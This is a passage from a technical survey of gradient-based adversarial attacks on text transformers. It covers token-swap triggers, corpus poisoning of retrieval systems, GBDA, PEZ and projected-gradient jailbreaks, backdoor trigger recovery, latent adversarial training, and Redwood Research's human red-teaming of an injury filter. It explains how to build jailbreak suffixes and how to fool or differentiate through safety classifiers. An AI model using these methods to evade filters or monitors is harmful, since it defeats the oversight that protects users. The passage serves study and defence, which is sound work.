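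Word counts explained less of the results on question answering, where the trigger was meant to make a model pick a preset wrong answer from a paragraph. A trigger for questions beginning with "who" succeeded 48.3 per cent of the time on the model used to create it, but only 4.2 to 21.9 per cent on three others. Triggers from this period also tend to be strings of unrelated words, which simple heuristics can easily detect, as *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out.

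Later work applied the same averaging to transformers that search a document collection. These systems turn the query and every passage into vectors and return the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with the query's. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) repeated an earlier experiment that used HotFlip's estimate to write 50-token passages intended to rank highly for many queries. The original method computed a gradient for each pair of query and passage and took about four hours per passage. Since the score is a dot product, the average score over a batch of queries equals the score for the average query vector. Li and colleagues therefore computed a single gradient for that vector. This change and batch processing together cut the time to 15 minutes.

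They added ten such passages to a collection of 2.7 million from Wikipedia and measured how often at least one appeared in the top 20 results for a new question. The rate was 96.9 per cent for one retrieval model, 22.2 per cent for another and 2.9 per cent for a third, although all three were the same size. The passages transferred poorly between models, and the attack tended to be weaker against newer models.

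### AutoPrompt: the same search with a helpful aim

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the trigger search to find out what a transformer has already learned. They used BERT and RoBERTa, which are trained to fill in blanks. Each prompt consisted of the input, a few trigger tokens and a blank. To classify a film review, they added up the probabilities that the model gave to a small set of words for "positive" and to another for "negative", and compared the totals. The search left the model's weights unchanged and chose trigger tokens that lowered the loss by making the correct class more likely.

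For each trigger position, the search shortlists the k tokens with the best estimates, where k was usually 10 or 100, and runs the model once with each to find which one helps. Making the shortlist takes about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass, so most of the time is spent testing the candidates. Shin and colleagues also used one batch of examples to choose the candidates and another to score them, so the search is less likely to select a token just because it suits a single batch.

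With the prompts the search found, RoBERTa classified 91.4 per cent of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.2 per cent with a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. BERT improved more, from 63.2 to 82.3 per cent. Training all of RoBERTa's weights for the task gave 96.7 per cent. Shin and colleagues also tested factual knowledge by having BERT fill in blanks, such as a person's place of birth. Its first answer was correct 43.3 per cent of the time with their prompts, 31.1 per cent with handwritten ones and 34.1 per cent with the best single prompts that earlier researchers had mined from Wikipedia.

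Part of this gain may not reflect knowledge stored in the model. The search used up to 1,000 facts to choose the prompt for each kind of question, and a prompt can raise the score by making common answers more likely. Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and the correct answers from the prompts, but reported that the prompts often just favoured the majority answer when the training data were unbalanced. They also described the search as sometimes brittle, and most of its prompts made no sense to a reader.

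Other researchers have since found further uses for the swap estimate. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies it to a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. When e_b is the actual token and e_a is an empty placeholder, the dot product estimates how much that token contributed to the score, so one backward pass replaces a separate forward pass for every token. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the estimate to choose words in a model's written reasoning so that anyone who trains a copy on it without permission gets a worse model.

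### When the tokens change on the way to the model

A swap search works on a list of token numbers, but most systems accept text. The attacker has to decode the tokens into a string, and the system's tokenizer may split that string into different tokens. Suppose the vocabulary contains "un", "lock" and "unlock", and the search finds the pair "un", "lock", with a loss of 0.2. The decoded string is "unlock", which the tokenizer encodes as one token, and the loss for that token might be 0.9. The attack then fails even though the search used only real tokens and so had no rounding gap. The text is also one token shorter, which shifts everything after it by one position.

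Wallace and colleagues encountered this problem when they attacked GPT-2, an early text-generating language model. After each swap, they decoded the trigger and tokenized it again, so that the search continued from the tokens the model would really receive. Changes in tokenization rarely affected the search with triggers of three to six tokens, but longer triggers have more neighbouring pairs that might merge.

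Some tokens, even on their own, become a different token when decoded and encoded again. Wu and colleagues call these tokens unreachable and removed them all before their search began. This filter would not catch the example above, because "un" and "lock" are each unchanged on their own and merge only when adjacent, so an attacker has to check the whole string.

The swap estimate also assumes that each token has one fixed embedding. ELMo, a model that some classifiers used to produce word embeddings, gives the same word a different vector in each sentence, so there is no fixed list of word embeddings to search. Wallace and colleagues instead swapped individual characters, whose embeddings in ELMo are fixed. One made-up four-character word reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1 to 51.5 per cent.

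The mismatch noted for arrangement C is a harder problem, since an attacker cannot add the one-hot gradients of two models with different vocabularies. Wallace and colleagues did not face this problem when they averaged the gradients of two models, because both models used the same published word embeddings.

Matching the tokens that two vocabularies share solves only part of the problem, because swapping one token for one model can change several tokens for the other. Suppose model A's tokenizer splits "notebook" into "note" and "book", while model B's has a single token for the whole word. Replacing "book" with "pad" changes one token for A, but B's tokenizer might split the new word, "notepad", into "not", "ep" and "ad". B then has three tokens in place of one, and no single entry in its one-hot gradient estimates the effect.

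The true losses can still be added together, because each model can process the same string with its own tokenizer. An attacker can use A's gradient to choose a shortlist of swaps, decode each candidate into text, run both models on it and add the two losses. However, because the shortlist depends only on A's gradient, it may omit a swap that would help greatly with B but only slightly with A. Adding a second shortlist from B's gradient brings such swaps back in but requires more forward passes. Continuous mixtures of tokens, the main alternative to swaps, run into the same tokenizer mismatch, because B can't take a mixture over A's vocabulary as input.

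## 2021 to 2026: continuous stand-ins for tokens

A swap search tests only real tokens, so it has to jump from one to the next. With relaxation, the attacker instead adjusts a blend of tokens smoothly by gradient descent and turns it back into text at the end. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* introduced one such method, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA). It searches for a probability distribution over texts, and the attacker then samples adversarial examples from that distribution.

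### How GBDA works

GBDA gives every token in the vocabulary a score at every position of the text. The scores form a matrix Θ with one row per position and one column per token, and a softmax turns each row into probabilities. The search starts near the original text, with a score of 12 or 15 for each original token and 0 for all others. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a score of 12 gives the original token a probability of 0.84, and a score of 15 gives it 0.99.

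Simply drawing a token at each position would provide no gradient, just as when a generator writes text. GBDA therefore computes a smooth version of the draw, called a Gumbel-softmax sample. At one position, the share of token j is:

π̃_j = exp((Θ_j + g_j)/T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_v + g_v)/T)

Each g is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and T is a setting called the temperature. The probability that token j has the highest noisy score, Θ_j + g_j, equals its softmax probability, so picking the token with the highest noisy score would be the same as drawing a token from the softmax distribution. The formula replaces that pick with a mixture, which has a derivative with respect to Θ because the noise does not depend on Θ.

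Suppose two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, and adding noise of 0.2 and 0.7 raises them to 1.2 and 0.7. The first token makes up 62 per cent of the mixture at T = 1 and more than 99 per cent at T = 0.1.

The transformer then receives the mixed embedding Σ π̃_j e_j, in which each token's embedding counts in proportion to its share. If y is the correct class and z_k the classifier's logit for class k, the attack lowers this margin loss:

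max(z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k + κ, 0)

If κ = 5 and the logits are 4 for the correct class and 1 for the highest-scoring wrong class, the loss is 8. The loss reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 5, and a larger lead does not reduce it further.

Two further terms keep the text readable and close to the original. One measures how improbable the text is under a language model. The other compares the hidden state of each original token with its closest match in the altered text, giving rare words more weight. All the models take the same mixture as input, so attacking BERT with GBDA required training a language model that used BERT's tokenizer.

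The search takes 100 steps and, at each step, averages the gradient over 10 samples. It then draws up to 100 texts made of real tokens from the final probabilities, stopping when one fools the classifier. Even if only 5 per cent of such texts would fool the classifier, 100 draws would include at least one that does 99.4 per cent of the time.

### Results on text classifiers

On AG News, a collection of news articles in four classes, GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1 to 2.5 per cent. Across three transformers and five datasets, accuracy fell below 10 per cent in almost every case. These figures count an attack as successful only if the model still misclassified the text after it was decoded and tokenized again, a step that changed about 2 per cent of the tokens. Generating each example took about 20 seconds.

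The figures are also based on the assumption that the altered text keeps its original label. The GBDA paper measures similarity with a sentence encoder, which is a weaker check than asking readers. One of its successful attacks changed a statement that there was "no" assigned limit for a pesticide into one about a "varying" limit. The classifier had to compare this statement with another sentence, and its answer changed from "contradiction" to "entailment", which may well be right for the new wording.

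For the transfer test, they optimised Θ on GPT-2 and sent up to 1,000 of the resulting texts to a BERT classifier, which returned only labels. BERT's accuracy on AG News fell to 8.8 per cent after an average of 107 queries. A black-box attack that used BERT's scores reduced accuracy to 10.6 per cent and needed 213 queries.

### The rounding gap

GBDA lowers the loss of token mixtures, but the attack's success depends on the loss of real tokens. The two can differ, as with the toy loss from the token-swap example, f(e) = e₁² + e₂. Two tokens with embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0) each have a loss of 1, but an equal mixture of them lies at (0, 0), where the loss is 0. Gradient descent on the mixture moves toward this point, and the loss returns to 1 when the attacker picks either token.

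The rounding gap depends on how evenly the mixture is spread, which can be measured with the Gini index G, defined as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. G is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for an even split between two. In this toy example the mixture's loss is 1 − 2G, so the rounding gap is 2G. If the loss curved downwards instead, mixtures would look worse than real tokens, and the attack might miss a good token.

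Sampling at a low temperature gives the attacker losses closer to those of real tokens. For an even split, the average loss over Gumbel-softmax samples is 1/3 at T = 1 and about 0.90 at T = 0.1, compared with 1 for real tokens. But a low temperature weakens the gradient in most samples. In the example with noisy scores of 1.2 and 0.7, the derivative of the first token's share with respect to its score is 0.24 at T = 1, 0.07 at T = 0.1 and practically zero at T = 0.01. Only samples in which two tokens nearly tie still have a useful gradient, which is very large.

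Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that a low temperature doesn't make the attack settle on one token either. Each sample may be nearly a single token while Θ still divides its probability evenly between tokens. This is a problem when tokens must fit together. If an attack needs two neighbouring positions to hold either "A A" or "B B", and both positions are split evenly between A and B, half of all draws fail. With ten such pairs, only one draw in 1,024 gets them all right.

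An entropy penalty raises the loss for mixtures of several tokens. With a penalty of λG, the toy loss becomes 1 + (λ − 2)G, so the even mixture still has the lowest loss if λ is below 2, and a single token does if λ is above 2. In a real model the attacker doesn't know this threshold, and a large penalty from the start can fix a token before the attacker has used the gradient to compare it with others.

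*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) applies the attacker's loss to both the mixture and its most probable tokens. In the toy example, the second term would be 1 for either token, so the attacker would at least see that the mixture's loss of 0 was misleading. The attack uses this loss to create misspellings. Transformers that read word fragments have no gradient for single characters, so the attack splits a word into at least three fragments and replaces the middle ones.

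### Rounding during the search

The PEZ method in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) computes gradients at real tokens instead of mixtures. It keeps a continuous copy of each embedding. At every step it rounds the copy to the nearest real token, computes the gradient there and applies that gradient to the unrounded copy.

The filter from the first toy example shows why the continuous copy helps. Its logit is z = 6e − 1, and its vocabulary has tokens at 0.5, 0.35 and −0.6. The gradient is 6 everywhere, so a step size of 0.05 lowers e by 0.3. A search that keeps only the rounded value moves from 0.5 to 0.2, which rounds to 0.35, then to 0.05, which rounds to 0.35 again, so it gets stuck there. The continuous copy in PEZ moves from 0.5 to 0.2, then −0.1, then −0.4, which rounds to −0.6, the token that passes the filter. Wen and colleagues took this idea from training networks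 with binary weights, where rounding after each update causes a similar problem.

With the two tokens of the rounding-gap example, PEZ would never report a loss of 0, because it only evaluates real tokens. But it would keep switching between the two, because the gradient at each points towards the other. The final prompt is therefore not always the best one found. For its comparison, *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) ran PEZ for 3,000 steps and returned the best prompt.

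Wen and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost when a prompt is restricted to real tokens. They optimised the prompt to help the model, as in AutoPrompt. GPT-2 Large classified 80.8 per cent of film reviews correctly with only a fixed template, 88.1 per cent with a PEZ prompt added and 93.4 per cent with a soft prompt, which consists of freely optimised embeddings. The PEZ prompt thus achieved 58 per cent of the soft prompt's improvement.

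Two methods that round after every step did about as well as PEZ on GPT-2 Large, with 87.6 and 88.3 per cent accuracy. PEZ prompts transferred better to another language model, OPT with 6.7 billion parameters. They raised its accuracy from 58.7 to 72.4 per cent when the search also rewarded fluent text, while prompts from the other two methods reached 65.3 and 61.7 per cent.

### Projected gradient descent on mixtures

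Geisler and colleagues returned to mixtures, but without the softmax or the noise. Their attack optimises the probabilities at each position directly. After each gradient step, it projects them to the nearest valid set of probabilities, much as the attack on images projects pixels into their permitted range. For example, if three tokens have probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a step takes them to (0.8, 0.3, −0.1), the projection subtracts 0.05 from the first two and sets the third to 0, which gives (0.75, 0.25, 0).

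A softmax never gives a probability of exactly 0, so it keeps every token in the mixture. The projection removes most of them. In one run on the language model Falcon, it cut the number of candidate tokens per position from about 65,000 to about 10.

Another projection limits the Gini index. The mixture (0.75, 0.25, 0) has an index of 0.375. If the limit is 0.2, the projection moves it to about (0.89, 0.11, 0). In the rounding-gap example, this limit would keep the gap at or below 0.4. After every step, the attack takes the most probable token at each position, computes the loss of the resulting text and keeps the best text so far. Unlike GBDA, which can only replace tokens, the attack can also lengthen or shorten the text by gradually raising or lowering the model's attention to a position.

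Geisler and colleagues tested the attack's ability to find jailbreaks, prompts that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. They compared it with GBDA and with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a token-swap search from 2023. After 60 seconds per prompt on the open model Vicuna 7B, the attack success rate was 87 per cent for projected gradient descent, 83 per cent for GCG and 40 per cent for GBDA. Projected gradient descent ran 28.2 steps per second and GCG 0.3, because GCG tests a large batch of candidates at each step.

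The comparison has weaknesses. Geisler and colleagues ran their own attack on 25 prompts in parallel and divided the total time among them. They also judged success by matching patterns in the replies, which tends to overstate success. Akar (2026) found in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* that a check for refusal phrases gave roughly twice the success rate of a trained judge on the same kind of task.

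It is also unclear how much the entropy projection contributed. With variable length, the average loss on Vicuna was 0.085 without the projection and 0.078 with it, a difference smaller than either standard error (0.010 and 0.009). Geisler and colleagues credited most of the gain over GBDA to the choice of relaxation.

### Comparisons on one task

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge gave contestants a language model in which the organisers had planted 1,000 triggers, each an input that makes the model write one of 100 preset texts. The contestants knew the preset texts and had to find inputs that produced them. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports how closely the outputs from each method's inputs matched the preset texts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

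| Method | How it searches | Match with preset text |
|---|---|---|
| Universal triggers | token swaps | 0.030 |
| PEZ | continuous copy, rounded at each step | 0.052 |
| GBDA | Gumbel-softmax mixtures | 0.056 |
| GCG, public code | token swaps | 0.068 |
| ARCA | token swaps, gradients averaged over random tokens | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | token swaps | 0.987 |

PEZ, GBDA and the public version of GCG all did very poorly here. The winning team's version of GCG scored more than fourteen times as high as the public one, so tuning mattered more than the choice between swaps and mixtures. One team found that starting from a trigger already known to work for a different text made the search much faster. Most contestants eventually scored close to 1, and simple evolutionary searches without gradients could also reach that score, but hardly any of the inputs resembled the planted triggers.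 The winning team scored 0.167 for resemblance, about what random sentences of the right kind would get.

In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 optimisers more evenly, giving each the same limit on computation and the same task of making four language models likely to begin their answer with a given text. HotFlip came last, and GBDA and PEZ did worse than most of the others. The two best were variants of GCG. The ranking was nearly the same when Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the test on models for document search.

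GBDA had near-total success against BERT but did poorly at jailbreaking language models, which is a very different task. On AG News, it starts from a complete article and needs to change only a few words to switch the prediction among four classes. A jailbreak search starts from meaningless tokens, many of which must combine to make one particular reply likely. Because GBDA samples each position independently, the tokens it draws are much more likely to fail to work together in a jailbreak search.

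### Perturbations that never become text

An attacker who runs the model can feed it any vectors, without rounding them to tokens. This embedding-space attack doesn't work against a service that accepts only text. It does threaten open-weights models, though anyone who can carry it out could also retrain the model. Defenders use it mainly to generate adversarial training examples with little compute.

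Adversarial training needs new adversarial examples as the model changes. Geisler and colleagues estimate that a typical search over real tokens takes more than 100,000 calls to the model. Ten gradient steps on the embeddings take ten forward and ten backward passes. For 1,000 training examples, the gradient steps take 10,000 passes in each direction, while the search takes more than 100 million calls.

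Latent adversarial training makes the change to the hidden states inside the transformer. With h for the hidden states at one layer, δ for the change and θ for the weights, the training problem is:

min_θ average of [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} J_θ(h + δ) ]

The inner search looks for the change, of size at most ε, that most increases the training loss J, and the outer search adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. If the change enters halfway up the stack of layers, each inner step has to run only the upper half.

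In the early HotFlip experiments, training with adversarial noise on the embeddings protected the classifier against real text much less than training on real character changes did. Training on continuous attacks was more successful with large language models. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) trained five models on embedding-space attacks and found them substantially more robust to jailbreaks made of real text. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) reported that their method outperformed a defence trained on prompts found by search, with far less computation.

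This protection is not guaranteed, because training only covers changes up to size ε, and swapping one token for another can move an embedding much further. In the rounding-gap example, the two tokens are 2 units apart, so training with ε = 0.5 does not cover a swap between them.

A successful embedding-space attack does not prove that any text would have the same effect. Without the token at −0.6 in its vocabulary, the toy filter would block every text, but gradient descent would still find the passing input e = 0.15. Soft prompts also tend to fit one system very closely. Wen and colleagues optimised them to match images according to CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, and then gave them to an image generator that used the same text encoder. The resulting pictures resembled the originals less than pictures generated from PEZ's real tokens did.

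Akar tested how often text can reproduce a change to a model's hidden states. Adding a "German" direction to the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, at four layers and just before its answer began, made the model answer 90 per cent of 30 English prompts in German. For each prompt, Akar then used GCG to search for 20 extra tokens that would produce the same hidden states. With these tokens, the model answered in German 86.7 per cent of the time.

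Text suffixes were a poorer substitute for changing the hidden states directly when the direction suppressed refusals. The direct change made the model comply with 11 of 22 harmful requests, according to a trained judge, but the best suffixes did so for only 6. Suffixes that work on the other five may not exist, or GCG may have missed them, and there are too many combinations of 20 tokens to try them all.

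## 2021 to 2022: Redwood Research's filter for a story generator

The attacks described so far ran automatically. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, instead hired people to attack a text filter and gave them a tool that used the gradient to highlight promising words. Redwood wanted a story generator that, as far as anyone could tell, never wrote about a new injury. Injuries stood in for catastrophic behaviour by a future AI system, which must not happen even once.

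An outside account, Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, describes the plan. Redwood would train a classifier, pay people to find violent sentences that the classifier scored as harmless, retrain it on thousands of these, and then test whether anyone could still fool it.

### The filter

Ziegler and colleagues' system uses arrangement B, where a separate classifier checks a generator's output. The generator is GPT-Neo-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which they trained further on fan fiction. They used only the alphabetically first part of their archive, which included many stories about Alex Rider. The generator takes three sentences of a story, the prompt, and generates a fourth, the completion. The classifier is a version of DeBERTa, a transformer with 304 million parameters. It takes the prompt and completion together and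 outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the completion is to introduce an injury. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the completion and draws another. After 100 failed draws, it outputs nothing.

The final classifier had a very strict threshold of 0.0018, so a sentence passed only if its estimated chance of injury was below 0.18 per cent. This blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the generator could always produce another, and quality hardly fell. Raters preferred filtered completions to unfiltered ones 49.4 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, where 50 per cent would mean no loss of quality. However, they saw only one new sentence at a time, so quality might fall more in a longer story.

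### Why people had to judge the failures

Attacks such as HotFlip make small edits and assume that the correct label stays the same. Redwood's attackers could write anything, so someone had to check the label of every example. An adversarial example needed both a low injury score and a real injury. The easiest way to lower the score is to remove the injury, so an automatic search that only lowered the score might produce a harmless sentence that the filter should pass. The only program that could check for an injury was the classifier under attack.

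Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to use the most natural reading of the text. A completion counted as injurious if it introduced a new injury at least as bad as a bruise or cut to a living person or animal, or made a known injury worse than the prompt suggested. Illness and death also counted. Pairs of labellers disagreed on 0.39 per cent of ordinary examples but on 10.2 per cent of adversarial ones, according to the paper's appendix. In an early test, one contractor submitted an example every 7 minutes, but labellers rejected so many that a successful one took 20 minutes on average.

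In a podcast interview with Filan (2022), *17 - Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler defended choosing a task that needs human judges. He argued that researchers with an automatic checker might be tempted to run it far more often than they could consult people about a real catastrophe.

Redwood let the attackers write the completion as well as the prompt, partly because this produced examples faster and partly because it wanted a classifier that would work in unusual situations, where a future system might behave quite differently from normal. Some of these examples hardly matter in practice, though. If the generator would write a sentence only once in a billion draws, the classifier's mistake on it would almost never reach a reader.

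### Three rounds of adversarial training

Redwood trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled examples from fan fiction, then collected adversarial examples in three rounds and retrained it after each.

| Round | Source of the examples | Number for training | Share injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | people writing by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | paraphrases by GPT-3, a large language model | 12,514 | 21% |
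| 3 | people rewriting with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased the successful human-written examples from the first. Ziegler and colleagues kept only the paraphrases that still got past the classifier, and people labelled those. To keep the comparison fair, the team removed one ordinary example for each adversarial one they added, so every classifier trained on the same number of examples. The team also tried to train a language model to write the attacks, without success.

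Redwood also trained all four classifiers, including the baseline, on slightly perturbed copies of their inputs, a technique related to latent adversarial training, but people could still fool them. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that training on small automatic word swaps does not improve robustness to human attackers, while training on human attacks works but is expensive. It proposes using a limited number of human attacks to generate more of the same kind.

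### What the gradient did

In the first round, attackers typed text into a web page and watched the score change. The tool for the third round added two features, and only one of them used the gradient. It highlighted in yellow the tokens that were most likely to affect the score. For a token with embedding e_i and a classifier score s, the strength of the highlight was:

saliency_i = ‖∂s/∂e_i‖

A token's saliency is the length of the gradient vector at its embedding. If the gradient is (0.3, 0.4) at one token and (0.1, 0) at another, their saliencies are 0.5 and 0.1, so the first token gets the stronger highlight.

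The gradient's length shows where a change might matter but not which change to make. At the first token, a swap that moves the embedding by (−1, 0) lowers the score by an estimated 0.3, a move of (1, 0) raises it by 0.3, and a move of (0.8, −0.6) leaves it unchanged. HotFlip's dot product would distinguish these three swaps, but Redwood's highlight is the same for all of them.

The other feature suggested new words when an attacker clicked on a token or on the gap between two tokens. A second DeBERTa model, a masked language model trained to fill in blanks, proposed words that suited the context, unlike the jumbled tokens of most universal triggers. The tool then ran the classifier on the candidates and sorted them by how much they lowered its score. Using actual scores avoided the errors of a first-order estimate and required no gradient, so an attacker with black-box access to scores could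 have built the same list.

The attacker could pick a word from the list or ignore it, and could edit any of the text by hand, repeating this until the score fell below 0.05. In one session that Ziegler and colleagues published, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.27 in eight minutes and to 0.066 after another seven. The attacker then added a clause by hand, and the score rose to 0.11. This was therefore a human attack with some white-box help, without automated gradient descent.

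Nobody knows how much the gradient contributed. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) acknowledged that the team had not analysed the highlighting or any other feature separately. Any speed-up from the tool may have come mostly from the list of replacement words.

### Results on ordinary stories

To measure failures in normal use, Redwood collected 100,033 completions for randomly chosen prompts, and labellers found injuries in 2,447, or about 2.4 per cent. The baseline classifier missed two of these. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that with this classifier as a filter, about 0.003 per cent of the system's outputs, or one in 33,000, would contain an injury.

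They could not get this estimate by counting failures among the completions that passed, because the system redraws until a completion passes. Suppose a test set has one completion for each of 1,000 calm prompts and 1,000 battle scenes. All the calm completions pass and are harmless. Only 100 of the battle completions pass, and 10 of those contain an injury the classifier missed. The failure rate among passing completions is 10/1,100, or 0.9 per cent. In use, the system redraws for each battle scene until a completion passes, so half of its outputs come from battle scenes. A tenth of those contain an injury, so the true failure rate is 5 per cent.

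The remedy is to weight each passing sentence by w = 1/p, where p is the share of completions for its prompt that pass:

failure rate ≈ Σ w·c / Σ w

Here c is 1 if people labelled the sentence injurious and 0 if not. In the example, calm sentences have a weight of 1 and battle sentences a weight of 10, which gives (10 × 10)/(1,000 + 1,000), the correct 5 per cent. Ziegler and colleagues estimated p by drawing 100 further completions for a prompt.

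The method gives a few mistakes a lot of weight, and the test found only four different missed sentences across all four classifiers. Ziegler and colleagues considered only one of them clearly injurious. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the baseline ran from zero to 0.007 per cent, but they warned that it was probably too narrow, since the sample could easily have missed a rare failure with a large weight.

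Adversarial training did not measurably contribute to this reduction from 2.4 to 0.003 per cent. The baseline had already achieved it with a strict threshold and a generator that could discard sentences. The final classifier's estimated rate was 0.002 per cent, but it also missed two injuries, and the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty. Ziegler and colleagues credited much of the reliability to the threshold and did not know whether such a strict one would be practical for other writing tasks.

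### Results against attackers

For the final tests, the attackers had to get the score below the real threshold of 0.0018 instead of 0.05. For an example that starts at a score of 0.68, this meant lowering the logit by 7.1 instead of 3.7, since the logit is about 0.75 at the start, −2.9 at a score of 0.05 and −6.3 at 0.0018.

The final conference version of the paper gives the average number of minutes that contractors needed for each successful example, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

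| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 (16 to 24) | 13 (12 to 14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 (31 to 67) | 26 (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time attackers needed, with or without the tool. The tool made them 1.5 times as fast against the baseline and 1.7 times as fast against the final classifier. Contractors without the tool could still see the exact score after each edit, so the comparison does not show how they would have done with only a pass-or-fail result.

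The first version of the paper had suggested that the tool was much more powerful. In an informal test, one contractor produced an adversarial example every 20 minutes with it and only one in 3.5 hours without it, a tenfold difference. But one success is too few to estimate a rate reliably. If this contractor had averaged one success an hour without the tool, so that the tool only tripled their speed, they would still have had at most one success in 3.5 hours about 14 per cent of the time (assuming that successes come at random). The later figures are more reliable, though they also depend on which people did the work.

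Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the examples that had fooled the others. The final classifier caught most of the examples aimed at earlier versions, while examples aimed at the final one fooled the earlier ones nearly as often. This suggests that training had removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed milder, but that judgement came from one researcher, who rated ten examples per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled.

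### The reassessment

In its first announcement, Redwood presented these results as progress towards preventing catastrophic failures in future systems. By August 2022 Ziegler was telling Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". In September dmz wrote that the announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. The main measurements had not changed, but the team had done two quick follow-up experiments.

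In the first, Nate Thomas of Redwood used the tool to look for a blatant failure. He had one after about 40 minutes: a quiet romantic scene followed by a completion that kills a character in its first few words and then turns into an unrelated list. The classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of being injurious, low enough to pass. Thomas had replaced many of the words in the list several times, each time with the best available substitute, which is close to a greedy token-swap search done by hand. Contractors needed 26 minutes to find a typical example, which was much vaguer, so blatant failures were not much harder to find for someone looking for them. The paper's appendix already contained a similar case, which had taken a researcher about an hour to find.

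The other experiment showed that the classifier had barely learned from its adversarial training data. At an ordinary decision threshold of 0.5, it labelled more than 99 per cent of the tool-assisted rewrites in a validation set as harmless. In the training set, 79 per cent of such rewrites were labelled injurious. That figure probably includes the "unsure" cases, which Redwood treated as injurious in training.

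The strict threshold explains how this can be true even though the final classifier caught most of the earlier attacks. Suppose adversarial training raises the score of an injurious sentence from 0.001 to 0.01. The filter now blocks the sentence because its score is above the threshold of 0.0018. But the classifier still rates it as 99 per cent likely to be harmless, so it has not learned to recognise the injury.

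The reassessment offers several explanations. The classifier was small and was trained on only about 6,000 adversarial examples written by people. Most were borderline, because Redwood had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury, and the easiest way to do that was to make the injury vague. In a typical example, a character's remark implies that someone slit another person's throat the day before. Training on hints like this did little to improve the classifier on sentences that state a death outright.

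Redwood also retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so the contractors could keep reusing strategies that worked. Surge AI, which supplied many of the contractors, reports that simple tricks such as euphemisms and double negatives failed, but that once the contractors had found a few successful strategies, they concentrated on variations of those. Frequent retraining might have forced them to find new ones.

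The doubled attack times may overstate how much the classifier improved. Text written with the tool often reads oddly, and the classifier may have learned to block odd text. It would then block more of the contractors' attempts without being better at detecting injuries in normal prose. dmz suspected that much of the measured gain came from this. More rounds of training might have helped, because once the classifier blocked everything that looked like an attack, attackers would have had to write examples that looked normal.

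The last explanation is that injuries were a poor stand-in for the catastrophes Redwood worried about. A small classifier can miss an injury because it does not understand the scene. A larger model would do better, but researchers would learn little about alignment from the improvement. But sabotaging a data centre takes skill, and a model capable of it should also be able to refrain. dmz suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the generator itself to avoid them, so that any failure would require some competence.

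### Objections from readers

Quintin Pope, commenting on the reassessment, gave Thomas's example to GPT-3. GPT-3 answered incorrectly when asked directly whether the text contained violence, but it found the death when Pope's prompt made it go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that an example built to fool one model will often fail on another, and that the test should be how easily someone with the tool could find a failure in the new model. Pope answered that GPT-3 had made the same mistake until it reasoned in writing, so the reasoning had made the difference. One success does not show how well such a classifier would withstand a determined attack, and nobody in the discussion had tried such an attack.

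Pope noted that a classifier of this kind gives an attacker no single logit to differentiate and a defender no score on which to set a strict threshold. Sam Marks suggested a way for the attacker to backpropagate through the written reasoning. For the defender, Pope proposed drawing n answers and blocking the sentence if at least k of them report violence. If each answer has an independent 0.7 probability of catching a certain injury, ten answers will all miss it about six times in a million. An attacker would look for sentences where that probability is much lower.

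Other readers thought Redwood was now being too hard on itself. Nathan Helm-Burger wrote that an unfinished task has not necessarily failed, and that the obvious next step was to use the classifier to train a generator that avoids violence. Another commenter, aog, pointed to a method from Meta in which a classifier steers the generator at every token, so the generator does not have to write whole sentences and throw most of them away.

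When asked why the project had ended despite the team's many ideas for fixing it, dmz replied that most of the changes would have meant starting over. The team moved to simpler tasks where a program can check whether an output is a failure, so that they could test attacks and retrain without waiting for contractors.

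## 2022 to 2025: gradients through text the transformer writes

In the comments on dmz's reassessment, Quintin Pope pointed out that if a filter reasons in writing before giving its verdict, an attacker has no single number to differentiate. Sam Marks replied that one could add a classification head that scores the original text and the written reasoning together. An attacker willing to store every forward pass the model made while writing could then backpropagate from that score to the original text.

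Marks supposed that the method would not work at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token. He added that the gradient would cover only the reasoning the model had written, and would miss the effect of anything it might have written instead.

### What ordinary backpropagation reaches

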